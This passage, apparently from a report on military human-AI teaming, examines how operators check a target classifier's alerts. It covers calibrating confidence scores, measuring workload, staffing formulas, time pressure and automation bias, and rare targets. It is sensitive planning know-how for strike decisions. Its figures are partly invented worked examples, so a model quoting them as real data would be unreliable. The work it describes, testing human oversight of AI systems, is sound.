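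A fourth group provides a cleaner comparison because its players saw cards selected in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but the researchers had adjusted the machine's number to fit players' own confidence. The adjustment cut the alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 and improved final guesses by about two percentage points. The evidence for that gain was strong when players' first guess was right but weak when it was wrong. A follow-up, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), adds a theoretical reason to want alignment, since perfect alignment lets people or programs learn the best decision rule more efficiently. It does not establish how much a trained operator would gain.

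#### What the remedy asks of an operator

The adjustment in the fourth group is called multicalibration, which means that developers calibrate the number separately for each level of operator confidence. In the example with decoys, the machine would show 5%, 75%, 85% or 35%, depending on what the operator had said first.

The operator would have to record a judgment on every alert in the shift before seeing the machine's figure. Developers would need enough confirmed cases at each level of confidence, and might have to collect new ones for operators who use the word "confident" differently. The adjusted number would already include the operator's judgment, so if it showed 35% and she raised it because the vehicle looked right to her, she would be counting her own impression twice. She would do best to follow the number, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the decision remains hers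 and the machine only supports it.

Another possible remedy is to exaggerate the displayed probability. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez cite experiments in which people sometimes decided better with uncalibrated probabilities than with calibrated ones, perhaps because people move the criterion too little, as they did in the dot experiments. If operators move it only half as far as they should, a machine could display an 84% probability as 97% and produce about the right shift. This seems unwise for a weapon system, because an operator who took the 97% literally would trust the alert too much, and so would a commander or lawyer who read the same figure later in the process. Practice with feedback is safer to try first, although the students in the dot experiments had feedback on every trial and still moved the criterion too little.

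A service can test for an alignment problem. Testers sort confirmed cases by the operator's first judgment and the machine's score, then look for places where the share of real targets falls when it should rise. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used three levels of human confidence and eight bands of machine confidence, and ignored any cell with fewer than 30 cases. Putting 30 cases in each of the 24 cells takes at least 720 confirmed cases. A share near 50% in a cell of 30 is still uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way, so a small test would reveal only severe failures like the one with the decoys.

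## Measuring workload and setting how many cases one operator may handle

On the road with 100 launchers, the classifier raises 585 alerts in a 12-hour shift. Checking them all takes 9.75 hours at one minute per alert. At three minutes per alert it takes more than 29 hours, which is too much for one operator however good the display is. To decide how many operators a shift needs, planners have to know how long a proper check takes and how much of the shift people can spend checking before their work suffers.

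### What counts as workload

OGHFA's *Workload*, an aviation safety guide, defines workload as the resources a task requires divided by the resources the operator has available. Forty-nine alerts an hour are therefore a heavier workload for a novice than for an experienced analyst, and a heavier one for the same analyst after a poor night's sleep.

The psychologist Christopher Wickens argued in his multiple resource theory that people have several kinds of mental resources, and that two tasks interfere most when they need the same kind. He separated seeing from hearing, spatial from verbal material, and perceiving and thinking from responding. An operator comparing a vehicle's outline with a reference picture can probably follow a radio message at the same time, but cannot read a chat window, because both tasks need the eyes. Writing a report while listening to the radio is hard because both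 tasks use words.

Using different senses helps only up to a point. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) starts from the principle that people can solve only one complex problem at a time, so other problems have to wait.

Fatigue, stress and boredom differ from workload, although they often accompany it. Fatigue is a loss of capacity after long work or too little sleep. Stress is a reaction to threat or pressure, and an operator can feel it during an easy task if a mistake might kill someone. Boredom usually comes from having too little to do. HPOG's *Workload* (2016), a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, warns that people may also perform badly when their workload is too low.

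*Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2021) used separate questionnaires for workload and fatigue. In the study, 22 US Army drone operators verified alerts from a simulated target-identification system that was 90% accurate for half of them and 70% accurate for the rest. Most started at about 6 p.m., after a duty day that had begun at 5:30 a.m. Among the least tired operators, those with the 90% system trusted it 0.41 points more than those with the 70% system trusted theirs. Among the most tired, the difference was 5.02 points. With 22 people spread over six groups, this could easily be chance, and two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the systems. Recording fatigue is still worthwhile because testers could otherwise mistake its effects for those of the display or the number of alerts.

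### Four kinds of measurement

The most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, operators rate it on six scales:

- mental demand
- physical demand
- temporal demand, meaning time pressure
- performance, meaning how well they think they did
- effort
- frustration

Testers average the six ratings, or weight them by how much each operator says each scale mattered. The result shows how demanding the task felt as a whole, but a short rush in a quiet shift may barely affect it. No standard score marks the point at which an operator counts as overloaded. In a study of automation bias, the performance scale can mislead, because an operator who accepts wrong labels without noticing will believe that everything went well.

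A secondary task measures spare capacity. For example, an operator checking alerts might also have to press a button at each tone, and slower presses suggest that the operator has less attention to spare. But the extra task adds work, and Wickens's theory implies that a tone may be a poor test of someone whose eyes are overloaded. Cummings and Mitchell used a more realistic task, in which operators had to answer questions from a simulated superior officer during the mission.

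Eye and heart measurements monitor an operator continuously without interrupting the work. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, and the variation in time between heartbeats tends to fall. But pupils also react to screen brightness, and the heart reacts to stress, movement and coffee. For alert checking, eye tracking may be most useful for showing whether the operator looked at the second sensor before accepting a label.

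Time occupied, or utilization, is the time an operator spends on tasks divided by the total time. It is the easiest measure to use in planning because planners can estimate it before the system is built. *Operator work load* tested three measures on a large interactive computer system and found two of them useful and easy to apply: the ratio of time required to time allowed, and operators' own ratings of time stress. Cummings and Mitchell call utilization a gross measure because it does not distinguish between kinds of work. A minute spent on an obvious lorry counts the same as a minute on a vehicle half hidden by trees. If the software records only clicks, it will count an operator who is thinking about an image as idle.

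The measures can disagree, and the disagreement is often informative.

| Pattern | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| High ratings, little time occupied | Long periods of watching, or worry about the consequences |
| Low ratings, most of the time occupied | Easy cases, or an operator who accepts labels with little checking |
| Steady ratings, slower answers to the secondary task | The operator is coping, but has less capacity in reserve |
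| Signs of strain in the heart data only | Stress or movement, not necessarily more work |

A recent maritime simulation shows how ratings and accuracy can diverge. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) had 35 people, mostly students, classify 30 vessels as friendly, uncertain or suspect within 12 minutes. Participants had to count how many of each vessel's seven features looked suspicious. The features changed twice, so anyone who inspected every vessel at the start and after each change had about eight seconds per inspection.

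Workload ratings on five of the NASA-TLX scales averaged 258 out of 500 and did not differ reliably between scenarios, but accuracy did, ranging from 77% to 85%. In the three main scenarios, participants missed 25% to 40% of the suspect vessels, usually labeling them uncertain instead. A military service that relied on the ratings would have judged the scenarios equally manageable. Ratings were about 19 points lower during training, when a card with the rules stayed in view, but accuracy did not differ reliably.

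### How an aid moves work

An aid that searches for targets can leave the operator with more work than before. Suppose an operator without one glances at each of the 10,000 vehicles for four seconds, which takes 11.1 hours, and picks out 150 for a proper check. The classifier removes the glances but produces 585 alerts to check. It saves time only if

N·s > (A − B)·t,

where N is the number of vehicles, s the time per glance, A the number of alerts, B the number of vehicles the operator would have checked anyway, and t the time per check. Here the two sides are equal when a check takes about 92 seconds. With one-minute checks, the classifier saves nearly four hours of work. With three-minute checks, it adds more than ten. The extra hours might still be worthwhile if the classifier finds launchers that the operator would have missed, but a service that expects it to reduce staff will be disappointed.

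The operator's work also changes from scanning a road to comparing images, consulting other sensors and writing reports, most of them about lorries. Only 90 of the 585 alerts are right, so at three minutes per check the operator spends almost 20 minutes for every launcher confirmed.

In the drone study by Wilson and colleagues, the operators' main job was to search a crowded area for one important person. The aid gave them a second job by alerting them to armoured personnel carriers, and they had to confirm or deny each alert before it disappeared from the screen. The researchers suggest that people who see monitoring an aid as an extra task may give it less attention as they tire.

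Cummings and Mitchell found that even an aid meant to reduce workload could add to it. Twelve people each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences, with three people using each of four versions of the software. One version highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became absorbed in improving the schedule, and in the busier sessions their drones waited as long for attention as those supervised by people who had only a text table. Drones waited significantly less with the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Three people per version is very few, but the result is a good reason to measure the time operators spend on an aid's suggestions as well as the time it saves.

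Automation often reduces workload, but a low workload score is not evidence that an operator could catch a classifier's mistake. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* summarises a meta-analysis by Onnasch and others, which found that more automation went with lower workload and better routine performance, but also with poorer awareness of the situation and poorer performance when the automation failed and people had to take over.

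The closest military simulations leave the main question open. Wilson and colleagues tested trained operators with a target-finding aid and gave them the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire, but reported no workload results. Schulze and colleagues report workload, but only for people working without an aid. They plan to test whether workload falls when they add Cognitive Shadow, software that learns from operators' past decisions and estimates its own reliability. The earlier experiment on choosing uncrewed vehicles measured workload with an aid, but only in students doing a single task.

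### Two operators or four

Once planners know how long a check takes, they can calculate the minimum number of operators:

operators = (alerts × time per check) / (length of shift × limit on time occupied),

rounded up. A common planning limit is 70%, or 8.4 hours of a 12-hour shift.

| Time per check | Total checking time | Operators needed | Time occupied, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 9.75 hours | 2 | 41% |
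| 2 minutes | 19.5 hours | 3 | 54% |
| 3 minutes | 29.25 hours | 4 | 61% |

One operator may handle 504 one-minute checks or 168 three-minute checks in a shift. In each case, any limit between 61% and 81% gives the same number of operators. The time per check matters much more, so planners should focus on measuring it.

Evaluators should measure the average time per case when operators have enough time to do their checks in full. In an exercise with too few people, operators may shorten their checks to keep up, and the resulting average would make the staffing look sufficient. The average should also include difficult cases and the time spent opening a second sensor feed and writing the report.

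Other duties reduce the time available for alerts. If each operator spends two hours of the shift on radio calls and handovers, 6.4 of the 8.4 hours remain, and three-minute checks require five operators instead of four.

The calculation also has to be redone for each road. If 2,000 of the 10,000 vehicles are launchers, the system produces 2,200 alerts, and checking each for three minutes would take 14 operators. If other intelligence narrows the search to 1,000 vehicles, as in the earlier example, there are 118 alerts, which one operator can check in about six hours, but the search misses the 20 launchers outside that area.

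A team's capacity may not grow in proportion to the number of operators. In *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles*, Cummings and Mekdeci ask whether a team's effort equals the sum of its members' efforts. Four people checking alerts have to agree on who takes which alert, and they may check the same vehicle twice or each assume that a colleague is checking it. An exercise to measure workload should therefore use the full team.

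### When alerts arrive in bunches

An average over 12 hours hides the busiest ten minutes. Even when alerts arrive at random, some come close together and have to wait. If the checks also vary widely in length, a standard queuing formula gives the average wait for a single operator:

average wait = time per check × u / (1 − u),

where u is the share of time occupied. With one-minute checks, the wait is 1 minute at 50%, 2.3 minutes at 70%, 9 minutes at 90% and 19 minutes at 95%. One operator handling all 585 alerts would be busy 81% of the time, and each alert would wait 4.3 minutes on average. A second operator working from the same queue would cut that to about 12 seconds.

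Real alerts may bunch much more than this, because vehicles travel in convoys and a patch of bad light can affect many images at once. Suppose a convoy sets off 60 alerts in ten minutes, and then the usual rate returns. Two operators making one-minute checks need another 34 minutes to clear the backlog, and four operators making three-minute checks need about an hour and a half. A launcher at the back of the queue could be many kilometres away by the time an operator checks its alert. Both teams still meet the 70% limit, because time occupied over the whole shift rises only to 44% for the team of two and 66% for the team of four.

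Planners therefore also need a limit on waiting, for instance that an operator must start 95% of checks within five minutes. The right limit depends on how soon the answer is needed. *Workload Thresholds for Human Performance Models* (Steinberg, Donohoo and colleagues, 2017) notes that overload is easy to define when a crew must finish its tasks before a threat arrives, and much harder when lateness has no such penalty. The paper's method also considers the longest time a crew member is fully loaded, the longest time without a break, and the effort of staying vigilant. These measures would reveal the convoy problem, which a shift average does not show.

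Operators also add delays that the queuing formula leaves out. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, waits in a queue averaged 35 seconds, while waits caused by the operator not noticing a problem averaged 264 seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. The researchers counted a problem as unnoticed when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing, so some of that time may have been silent thinking. Even so, the formula's waits are probably too short.

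### Where the 70% limit comes from

Cummings and Mitchell state that performance gets significantly worse when operators are busy more than 70% of the time. They did not test this themselves but cite three earlier works. *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control*, by Lee, Kolling and Lewis, describes two of these in more detail. In 1978, Schmidt combined air traffic control simulations with a queuing model and found that delays rose rapidly as controllers went from 65% to 75% busy. In 2007, Cummings and Guerlain found that people redirecting cruise missiles did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Lee and colleagues add that a 2010 study found the same effect in people supervising several drones with planning software.

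Three results fall near the same figure, but they are weaker support than they appear because not all of them concern human judgment. In the queuing formula, the average wait rises by about 60% as the share of time spent busy goes from 65% to 75%, and it rises faster after that. A machine making the checks would have the same delays. Schmidt's result is therefore a good reason to leave slack in a schedule, but it doesn't show that controllers thought less clearly at 75%.

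Lee and colleagues looked directly for an effect of workload on errors. Twenty-eight people from a university community chose speeds for simulated aircraft so that they would not collide, with breaks of 7.5 to 30 seconds. The researchers calculated the share of time each person had been busy since the start of the last break. The probability of an error rose steadily, from about 28% when people had been busy a third of the time to 33% when they had been busy 70% of the time and 36% when they had been busy 90% of the time, with no sudden change at the 70% level. The time since the last break rose along with the busy share, so it may explain part of the increase. Different patterns of work and rest gave similar error rates, and the effects did not build up from one period to the next. However, no trial lasted longer than 20 minutes, so the study provides little evidence about errors in the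 tenth hour of a shift.

*Operators' Load Monitoring and Management* proposes other cut-offs, with a warning at 80% of the greatest load an operator can manage without accidents and further action at 90%. These are percentages of a maximum load, whereas the 70% limit is a percentage of time, so they neither support nor contradict it.

Research on how many drones one person can handle has the same purpose as the limit, which is to leave operators some slack. The basic formula is

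number of drones = NT / IT + 1,

where NT is the time a drone can safely go without attention and IT is the time an operator needs to deal with it. A drone that needs one minute of attention and then flies alone for nine gives a capacity of ten, but this would keep the operator busy every minute. A 70% limit reduces it to seven. Cummings and Mitchell instead add waiting time to IT. If each drone waits two minutes, the capacity falls to 9/3 + 1, or four. With the waits they measured, the predicted capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the version of the software.

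The number of cases one operator can handle also depends on the task. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, one experienced operator could monitor the health and status of up to 15 drones, but could manage the missions and cameras of no more than three. Decision aids improved performance without raising that number much. According to the study, comparisons with other experiments are often inaccurate because automation, experience and the pace of operations differ. Similarly, the number of alerts an operator can handle by glancing at a label is a poor guide to the number they can check against a second sensor.

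For checking classifications, keeping operators occupied no more than 70% of the time is a reasonable starting point for a staffing plan, but staying below that limit does not prove that they are deciding well. When operators supervise drones, overload shows up as delay because a drone that needs help waits until someone attends to it. An operator checking alerts can remove the delay by accepting labels faster. Cutting each check from three minutes to one reduces the time occupied by two-thirds, so the workload looks manageable even if the operator never opens a second sensor feed. The limit for this task should therefore come from trials at several levels, perhaps 50%, 70% and 85%, that measure both how long checks take and how many wrong labels operators accept.

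## Testing decisions under time pressure and competing tasks

Operators who have too little time for the 585 alerts in a shift can keep up by shortening their checks. Testers need to find out what operators leave out of the shorter checks and which wrong labels they then approve.

### What a hurried operator leaves out

Suppose a full check has four parts: the drone image, a thermal camera, last week's photograph of the same spot and a call to an observer. An operator with one minute may look at the image, glance at the thermal camera and stop there.

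Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, recorded this kind of shortcut directly. They had 45 novices search X-ray images of bags for guns and knives by moving a small window across each greyed-out image with a mouse. One group had 10 seconds per bag and the other had 5. The 5-second group uncovered the image faster, but when a bag held no weapon, they stopped searching after seeing less of it. Accuracy was 90.4% with 10 seconds and 83.7% with 5, and most of the extra errors were missed weapons. Some of those misses may have been late answers, which the researchers counted as "no weapon".

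Hurried people also relied on habit. In each half of the session, 70% of the weapons lay in the same quarter of the image. With 10 seconds, people found weapons equally well wherever they were, but with 5 seconds they did 4.8 percentage points better in the usual quarter. An operator who has found launchers under trees all week may look there first and run out of time to search open ground.

Operators can also adopt the machine's answer instead of forming their own. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, explain this through anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust away from it with effort. A hurried person stops adjusting sooner and ends up closer to the machine's answer. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, used a computational model of an air traffic task to distinguish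 people who treat an aid as an adviser from people whose responses it more or less triggers. These two groups are hard to tell apart from a log of accepted and rejected labels, so a test should also record which sources each operator opened before deciding.

Time pressure can improve decisions when people would otherwise ignore a reliable aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed it and did as well as the aid alone or better.

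### How much more a hurried operator should accept

Accepting more of the machine's advice under pressure can be reasonable. The signal detection formulas in the section on weighting the output show when it is a mistake.

Suppose the four sources are independent and equally informative, and together give the operator a d′ of 1.5. An operator who uses only one of them would then have a d′ of 0.75. Suppose also that the machine's d′ is 2.0, half the vehicles are launchers, and the operator shifts the criterion optimally after every alert.

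| | Full check | One source only |
|---|---|---|
| **Both errors equally bad** | | |
| True alerts accepted | 97% | over 99% |
| False alerts accepted | 64% | 97% |
| **Destroying a lorry ten times as bad as missing a launcher** | | |
| True alerts accepted | 63% | 32% |
| False alerts accepted | 12% | 11% |

If only accuracy counts, an operator with little evidence of their own should accept nearly every alert, including nearly every false one. But if a wrong strike is ten times as bad as a miss, the same loss of evidence should make the operator refuse more alerts, and the share of false alerts accepted should barely change. If hurried operators accept many more false alerts in a test, this is therefore either a fault or a sensible response to the wrong instructions, depending on what the testers told them about how bad each error is.

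### Experiments with a time limit

The main hypothesis of *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2010) was that people planning missile strikes would rely more on automation to cope with time pressure. Other experiments have had mixed results.

Swaroop and colleagues asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to their symptoms. The software recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one the other 20%. Some participants saw the recommendation at once, and others had to give their own answer first. The researchers created time pressure with a countdown for the session and a 60-second timer for each alien, which turned red but let participants continue.

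In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who saw the recommendation immediately agreed with inferior or wrong advice 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison was also flawed because people who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers were removed, so the later untimed blocks didn't really measure unhurried decisions.

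In the second experiment, each of 316 people worked under only one condition, for 20 minutes. This time, the timers reliably increased agreement with poor advice among people who saw the advice immediately. Under time pressure, these people were faster than those who answered before seeing the advice, and about as accurate, but they followed more of the software's mistakes. Without time pressure, the order made no reliable difference to any of these measures. A military service that tests its display only without time pressure could miss this effect.

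Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, used a task closer to checking a label on an image. They showed 129 participants pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Each participant decided whether the photographs showed the same person, then saw a simulated recognition system's answer and could change their own. The researchers had told them that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

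| Viewing time | Final accuracy | Correct answers given up when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 77.6% | 44% |
| 5 seconds | 79.3% | 45% |
| 10 seconds | 79.8% | 31% |

People changed their answers more often under pressure, and the system helped them most when they had only 2 seconds. The apparent rise in automation bias in the last column was not statistically reliable, but the experiment could easily have missed a real increase because the system made only two mistakes at each viewing time.

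By a rough calculation from the published counts, people who disagreed with the system accepted its answer about half the time when it was right and about 40% of the time when it was wrong. To be more accurate than a system with 92.3% accuracy, they would have had to be 12 times as likely to reject wrong advice as correct advice, but they were only about one and a half times as likely. Even with 10 seconds, they fell far short. This may be partly because the faces disappeared before the system's answer appeared, so people could not look again.

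*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes three experiments at the Wharton School, in which a total of 1,372 people worked on puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Without telling participants, the researchers programmed a chatbot to give either the correct answer or a confident-sounding wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). In the second experiment, all 485 participants could use the chatbot, and half had only 30 seconds per puzzle, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

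Shaw and Nave report in their abstract that correct advice offset the negative effect of the time limit, and that wrong advice lowered accuracy with or without a limit. This does not show that the limit made people more likely to follow wrong advice. Accuracy can fall under a time limit simply because people reason less well in a hurry, so an experiment has to separate that loss from the effect of the advice.

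### Why the results differ

Rieger and colleagues gave participants an aid with 85% accuracy in half of the trials, and found no sign that they relied on it more with 5 seconds than with 10. They point out that participants were more accurate than the aid, averaging 88.3% without it and 86.3% with it. Relying on it more would therefore have been a poor strategy. They also note that earlier studies in which time pressure increased reliance had used much tighter limits, which may have left people little choice but to rely on the aid.

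| Task | Unaided people | Aid | Could people check the advice? | Did pressure make them follow the aid more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien medicines (Swaroop and colleagues) | about 58% | 70% | Yes, the rules stayed on screen | Yes, when the advice came first |
| Faces (Hua and colleagues) | 65% | 92% | No, the faces had gone | Yes, but no reliable rise in accepted errors |
| Luggage (Rieger and colleagues) | 88% | 85% | Partly, until time ran out | No |

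The first row's percentages are scores that give half a point for an inferior medicine. Three experiments cannot establish a rule, but these are consistent with a plausible one, that people under pressure rely on an aid mainly when it is better than they are, and that how much harm this does depends on whether they can still find its mistakes in the time left. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that catching a machine's error depends on how detectable the error is, how capable the person is and what the person can do about it.

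In a targeting cell, detectability can vary from case to case. A timber lorry in daylight is easy to recognise in a few seconds. A decoy may be impossible to recognise on the drone image however long the operator looks, yet obvious on the thermal camera. If opening the thermal feed takes 40 seconds, the operator has just enough time to check it under a 60-second limit but cannot do so under a 30-second limit. Accuracy on decoys could therefore drop sharply when the limit is cut from 60 to 30 seconds, and an average over all vehicles would hide much of the drop.

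### Aids that inform and aids that recommend

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared information aids with decision aids in a targeting simulation in which 18 people chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy. The information aid showed relevant facts, such as the distances between units, and left the person to compare them. The decision aids suggested possible engagements, and one version showed only the best one. The aids were right either 60% or 80% of the time.

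People made decisions faster with correct automation than by hand. When aids that were 80% reliable gave wrong output, all three types of decision aid reduced accuracy more than the information aid did. At 60% reliability, wrong output reduced accuracy with both kinds of aid. The difference at 80% probably arose because people given a list of distances still have to compare them and may notice an error, while people given a recommendation can accept it without making the comparison. With only 18 participants, the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction matters for Maven, which labels vehicles and also helps users match weapons to targets. Testers should not assume that operators who catch wrong labels will be equally good at catching wrong pairings of weapons and targets.

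People under pressure can misread an information aid. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The official US investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked as designed. The system's recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending.

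The investigators traced part of the error to a brief military-type signal that an operator wrongly linked to the airliner. They concluded that some of the crew then unconsciously interpreted later data to fit the attack they expected, and named stress and fixation on the task as possible major factors. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time. He decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible air threat, which left him little time to verify what his crew told him.

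The machine's data were right and the people departed from them, so this was not automation bias. Investigators can only infer what a crew was thinking, and one disaster does not show how common the error is. Still, a test with only wrong machine advice would miss a serious kind of failure. Some cases should pair correct output with a strong reason to expect something else, such as an intelligence warning of an attack that doesn't come. The whole team should take part, since the captain depended on what others read aloud.

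### When another task competes

A deadline cuts the time an operator has for one case, while a competing task lets the operator choose which of the two jobs to neglect. Performance may then suffer in the job that testers aren't watching.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had people fly a simulated drone, search the ground and monitor system gauges. One group had no aid for the gauges and another had a perfect one. Two more groups had aids that were 60% reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. The researchers tracked where people looked.

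Dixon and Wickens (2006) reported two related experiments, with 32 and 24 participants. When the aid often missed failures, participants did worse on their other tasks, apparently because they kept checking the gauges themselves. When it often raised false alerts, they handled the failures it did report less well. An operator of the launcher classifier could do well on its alerts while missing a radio call or losing track of a second road. Testers should set a required standard for each task and report the results for all of them, because operators could otherwise meet the standard on alerts by neglecting another task.

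### Countermeasures and their cost in time

Deciding before seeing the advice has the most evidence from tests under time pressure. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people working against the clock took 56 seconds per case if they answered first and 39 if they saw the recommendation at once. Those who answered first agreed with poor advice 42% of the time, compared with 56% for those who saw it at once. This difference in agreement was not statistically clear, but a similar one in the second experiment was. Two luggage-screening experiments with limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds also support deciding first. The shorter limit reduced performance with or without an aid when the advice came before the inspection, but only for people working unaided when the advice came afterwards.

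Answering first adds 17 seconds to each of 585 alerts, or about 2.8 hours per shift. If operators are occupied for at most 70% of their time, one-minute checks still need two operators and three-minute checks still need four. But answering first is not sufficient, because Hua's participants all did so and still gave up between 31% and 45% of their correct answers when the system was wrong. Swaroop and colleagues also warn, from earlier research, that experts who have already put work into a decision may pay less attention to correct advice.

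*Forced checks* could, for example, lock the "accept" button until the operator has opened the thermal feed. In the research that Swaroop and colleagues review, designs that demand more thought tend to take longer and reduce overreliance, but this does not show that a locked button would work in a targeting cell. Operators can open the feed without looking at it, which testers can detect with cases where only the thermal image reveals the mistake.

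Forced checks on all 585 alerts, at 40 seconds each, would take 6.5 hours. If the software required checks only before an acceptance, and operators wanted to accept 150 alerts, the checks would take 1.7 hours. Checking only before acceptances protects against destroying a lorry but not against dismissing a launcher, so it may be the right choice if destroying a lorry is much worse.

Giving each operator fewer cases is the most expensive option, because moving from one-minute to three-minute checks doubles the team from two to four. Swaroop and colleagues cite one experiment in which more time reduced the influence of the machine's recommendation, and another in which clinicians spent longer on cases with wrong recommendations but were still less accurate on them. Extra time probably helps most when the operator has another source to consult. If the operator has only one dark image, buying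 another sensor may be a better use of money than adding staff.

Rewards and feedback look less promising. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for each correct answer and gave them feedback. Overall performance changed, but wrong advice still lowered accuracy.

### Crossing workload with wrong advice

In the basic test, operators receive both correct and wrong advice at two or more levels of workload, and they also decide comparable cases without advice. Here are invented results for a classifier that is right 90% of the time.

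| | Enough time | Little time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 40% | 70% |
| Same mistake made without advice | 15% | 35% |
| Joint accuracy at 90% correct advice | 87% | 88.5% |

Joint accuracy rises under pressure, but operators accept 70% of the wrong advice, up from 40%. A reader who saw only the bottom row would conclude that pressure does no harm.

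The third row is needed to interpret the second, because hurried operators make more mistakes of their own and some would have chosen the wrong label without the advice. The advice adds 25 percentage points to the error rate on these cases when operators have enough time (40 − 15) and 35 when they have little (70 − 35). So 20 points of the 30-point rise come from poorer unaided judgment and 10 from the machine's greater influence. The two causes need different remedies, because deciding before seeing the advice may reduce the machine's influence but cannot replace evidence that the operator had no time to look at.

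Each workload level should have its own group of operators, because people in the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues carried their hurried habits into the relaxed blocks. Each operator can receive both correct and wrong advice, in random order. The groups should have similar experience and receive equally hard cases.

Test deadlines should be based on the operator's actual task. Laboratory limits range from 2 seconds for a pair of faces to 30 seconds for a puzzle, and *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making during Human-AI Interaction* (2025) gave people 15 or 4 seconds for morally difficult scenarios. Testers can learn little from these limits about a check that takes three minutes. If a full check takes three minutes and checking the thermal feed takes 40 seconds, sensible deadlines might be three minutes, one minute and 30 seconds, because the shortest leaves too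 little time to check the thermal feed. Testers who also want to know the effect of radio traffic should vary it separately from the deadline. Otherwise, they will not know whether operators need more time or fewer duties.

A study needs about 94 decisions on wrong recommendations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 40% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. That assumes the decisions are independent, which they won't be, because some operators follow advice much more than others. Swaroop and colleagues found that those who followed poor advice most in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too. If each operator sees ten wrong recommendations and the correlation between one operator's decisions is 0.1, the study needs 1.9 times as many decisions, or about 18 operators per group. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take about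 73 operators per group.

Ten wrong recommendations in a short session may be far more than operators would see on duty, and could make them unusually alert. If so, the test will underestimate how readily they accept wrong advice in service. It can still show the workload at which they start to accept more of it, and planners can limit the number of alerts per operator to keep workload below that level.

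## Testing with rare targets, false alarms and rare machine errors

Most experiments on operators are short and contain far more targets and machine errors than a real shift does. That saves time but hides three effects. People miss more targets when targets are rare, respond less to alerts when most are false, and watch a machine less closely when it has been working reliably.

### When launchers are rare

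Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent pictures on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. If operators behaved the same way, a balanced test would predict 7 misses among the 100 launchers on our road, but operators would miss 30 on the real shift.

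Rare targets affect experts too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, but Evans and colleagues point out that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

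False positives were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. Together with the miss rates, these imply that the radiologists' criterion was about 0.4 standard deviations stricter in the clinic and that their d′ was about 1.4 instead of 1.8, although the difference in d′ could be due to chance because there were only 50 cancers. A somewhat stricter criterion is sensible when targets are rare, and a radiologist who cared only about the total number of errors would have raised it by about 2.6 standard deviations. Whether 30% is too many misses therefore depends on how bad a miss is.

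A classifier changes the prevalence of targets that operators face. On our road, 15% of the flagged vehicles are launchers, compared with about 0.1% of the unflagged ones. An operator who checks alerts is therefore looking for fairly common targets, while one who searches the unflagged vehicles for missed launchers has a much harder job. Mitroff and Biggs studied searches for targets this rare in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using millions of trials from an airport-scanning game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, which may explain part of the gap.

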